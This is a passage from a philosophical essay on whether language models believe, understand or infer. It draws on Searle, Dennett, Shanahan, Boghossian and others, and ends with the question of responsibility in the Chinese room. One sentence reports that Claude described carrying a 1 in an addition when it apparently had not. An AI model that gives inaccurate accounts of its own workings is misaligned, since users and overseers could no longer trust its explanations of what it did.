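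Cappelen and Dever think we need none of this machinery. As Millière and Buckner explain their argument, we say literally that a chatbot answered our question, with as much justification as when we say it of a person. Answering makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so we are justified in attributing those too. Searle had anticipated arguments from ordinary speech by pointing out that we also say an automatic door "knows" when to open, and nobody infers that doors have minds. Cappelen and Dever could respond that we readily replace that description with one about a photoelectric cell, but have no such replacement for a long conversation. But we also say that a calculator answered a sum. Even if the argument works, we can't tell from "ChatGPT answered" whether the beliefs belong to the weights, the conversation or the character.

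In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan takes a position in between. In his view, we naturally use "belief" for creatures that change their behaviour when they find things out about the world. A simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water, so we should be careful about saying it believes the pot is full. We can be less careful as developers add images, web searches and other ways to act.

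### Understanding without anyone who understands

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for something that does the understanding. A spider builds a web that suits its prey without knowing why the shape works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this competence without comprehension. Similarly, a language model could contain a circuit that relates the thickness of ice to the load it can bear, and give good advice, without anything in or around the model comprehending ice.

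Sceptics can't simply adopt Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". As Kim summarises Dennett's view, comprehension consists of enough competences of the right kinds, and isn't an extra ingredient that some competent systems lack. Anyone who says that a model has "only" competence must therefore say which competences are missing. For Claude, these would include accurate knowledge of its own methods, because it described carrying a 1 in an addition when it apparently hadn't.

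Accounts of reasoning divide in a similar way. According to Millière and Buckner, Paul Boghossian holds that people draw an inference only if they take their premises to support the conclusion, which requires a subject who can take them that way. On other accounts, inference can happen below the level of the person, as long as the process follows a general procedure whatever its subject matter. Millière and Buckner describe a small transformer that learned to follow chains of variables in short programs. Given a = 7, b = a and c = b, such a system has to find that c is 7. The transformer used the same mechanism for different variable names and values. On the second kind of account, this comes close to inference, even if no subject takes the premises to support the conclusion.

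The natural objection is that understanding, like pain, must by definition belong to someone. Margaret Boden makes the related point that people understand English, and the brain only causes them to do so. If that is right, a circuit could at most be the basis of somebody's understanding, and only if there is somebody who understands.

We can grant that something must do the understanding but set few conditions on what it is. On an account like Freeborn's, which requires neither experience nor intention, it could be a running conversation. This gives the verb "understands" a subject, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks only persons can understand.

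Anyone who insists on that stricter definition still has to describe the difference between a circuit that works out new cases and a table of stored replies. Experiments on circuits are about this difference, whatever we call it. Dennett's followers could add that people are also built from processes that understand nothing, so there may be no exact point at which a subject appears.

The stricter definition does preserve a link between understanding and responsibility, which matters in practice. If a robot controlled from the Chinese room destroyed Tokyo, Searle would not be guilty, because he would not know what he was doing. If nothing else in the room was an agent, nobody there would be guilty, however accurately the system tracked the buildings. Understanding that belongs to no one could still make advice about ice reliable, but only the people who built, ran or relied on the system could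 be held responsible for a mistake.
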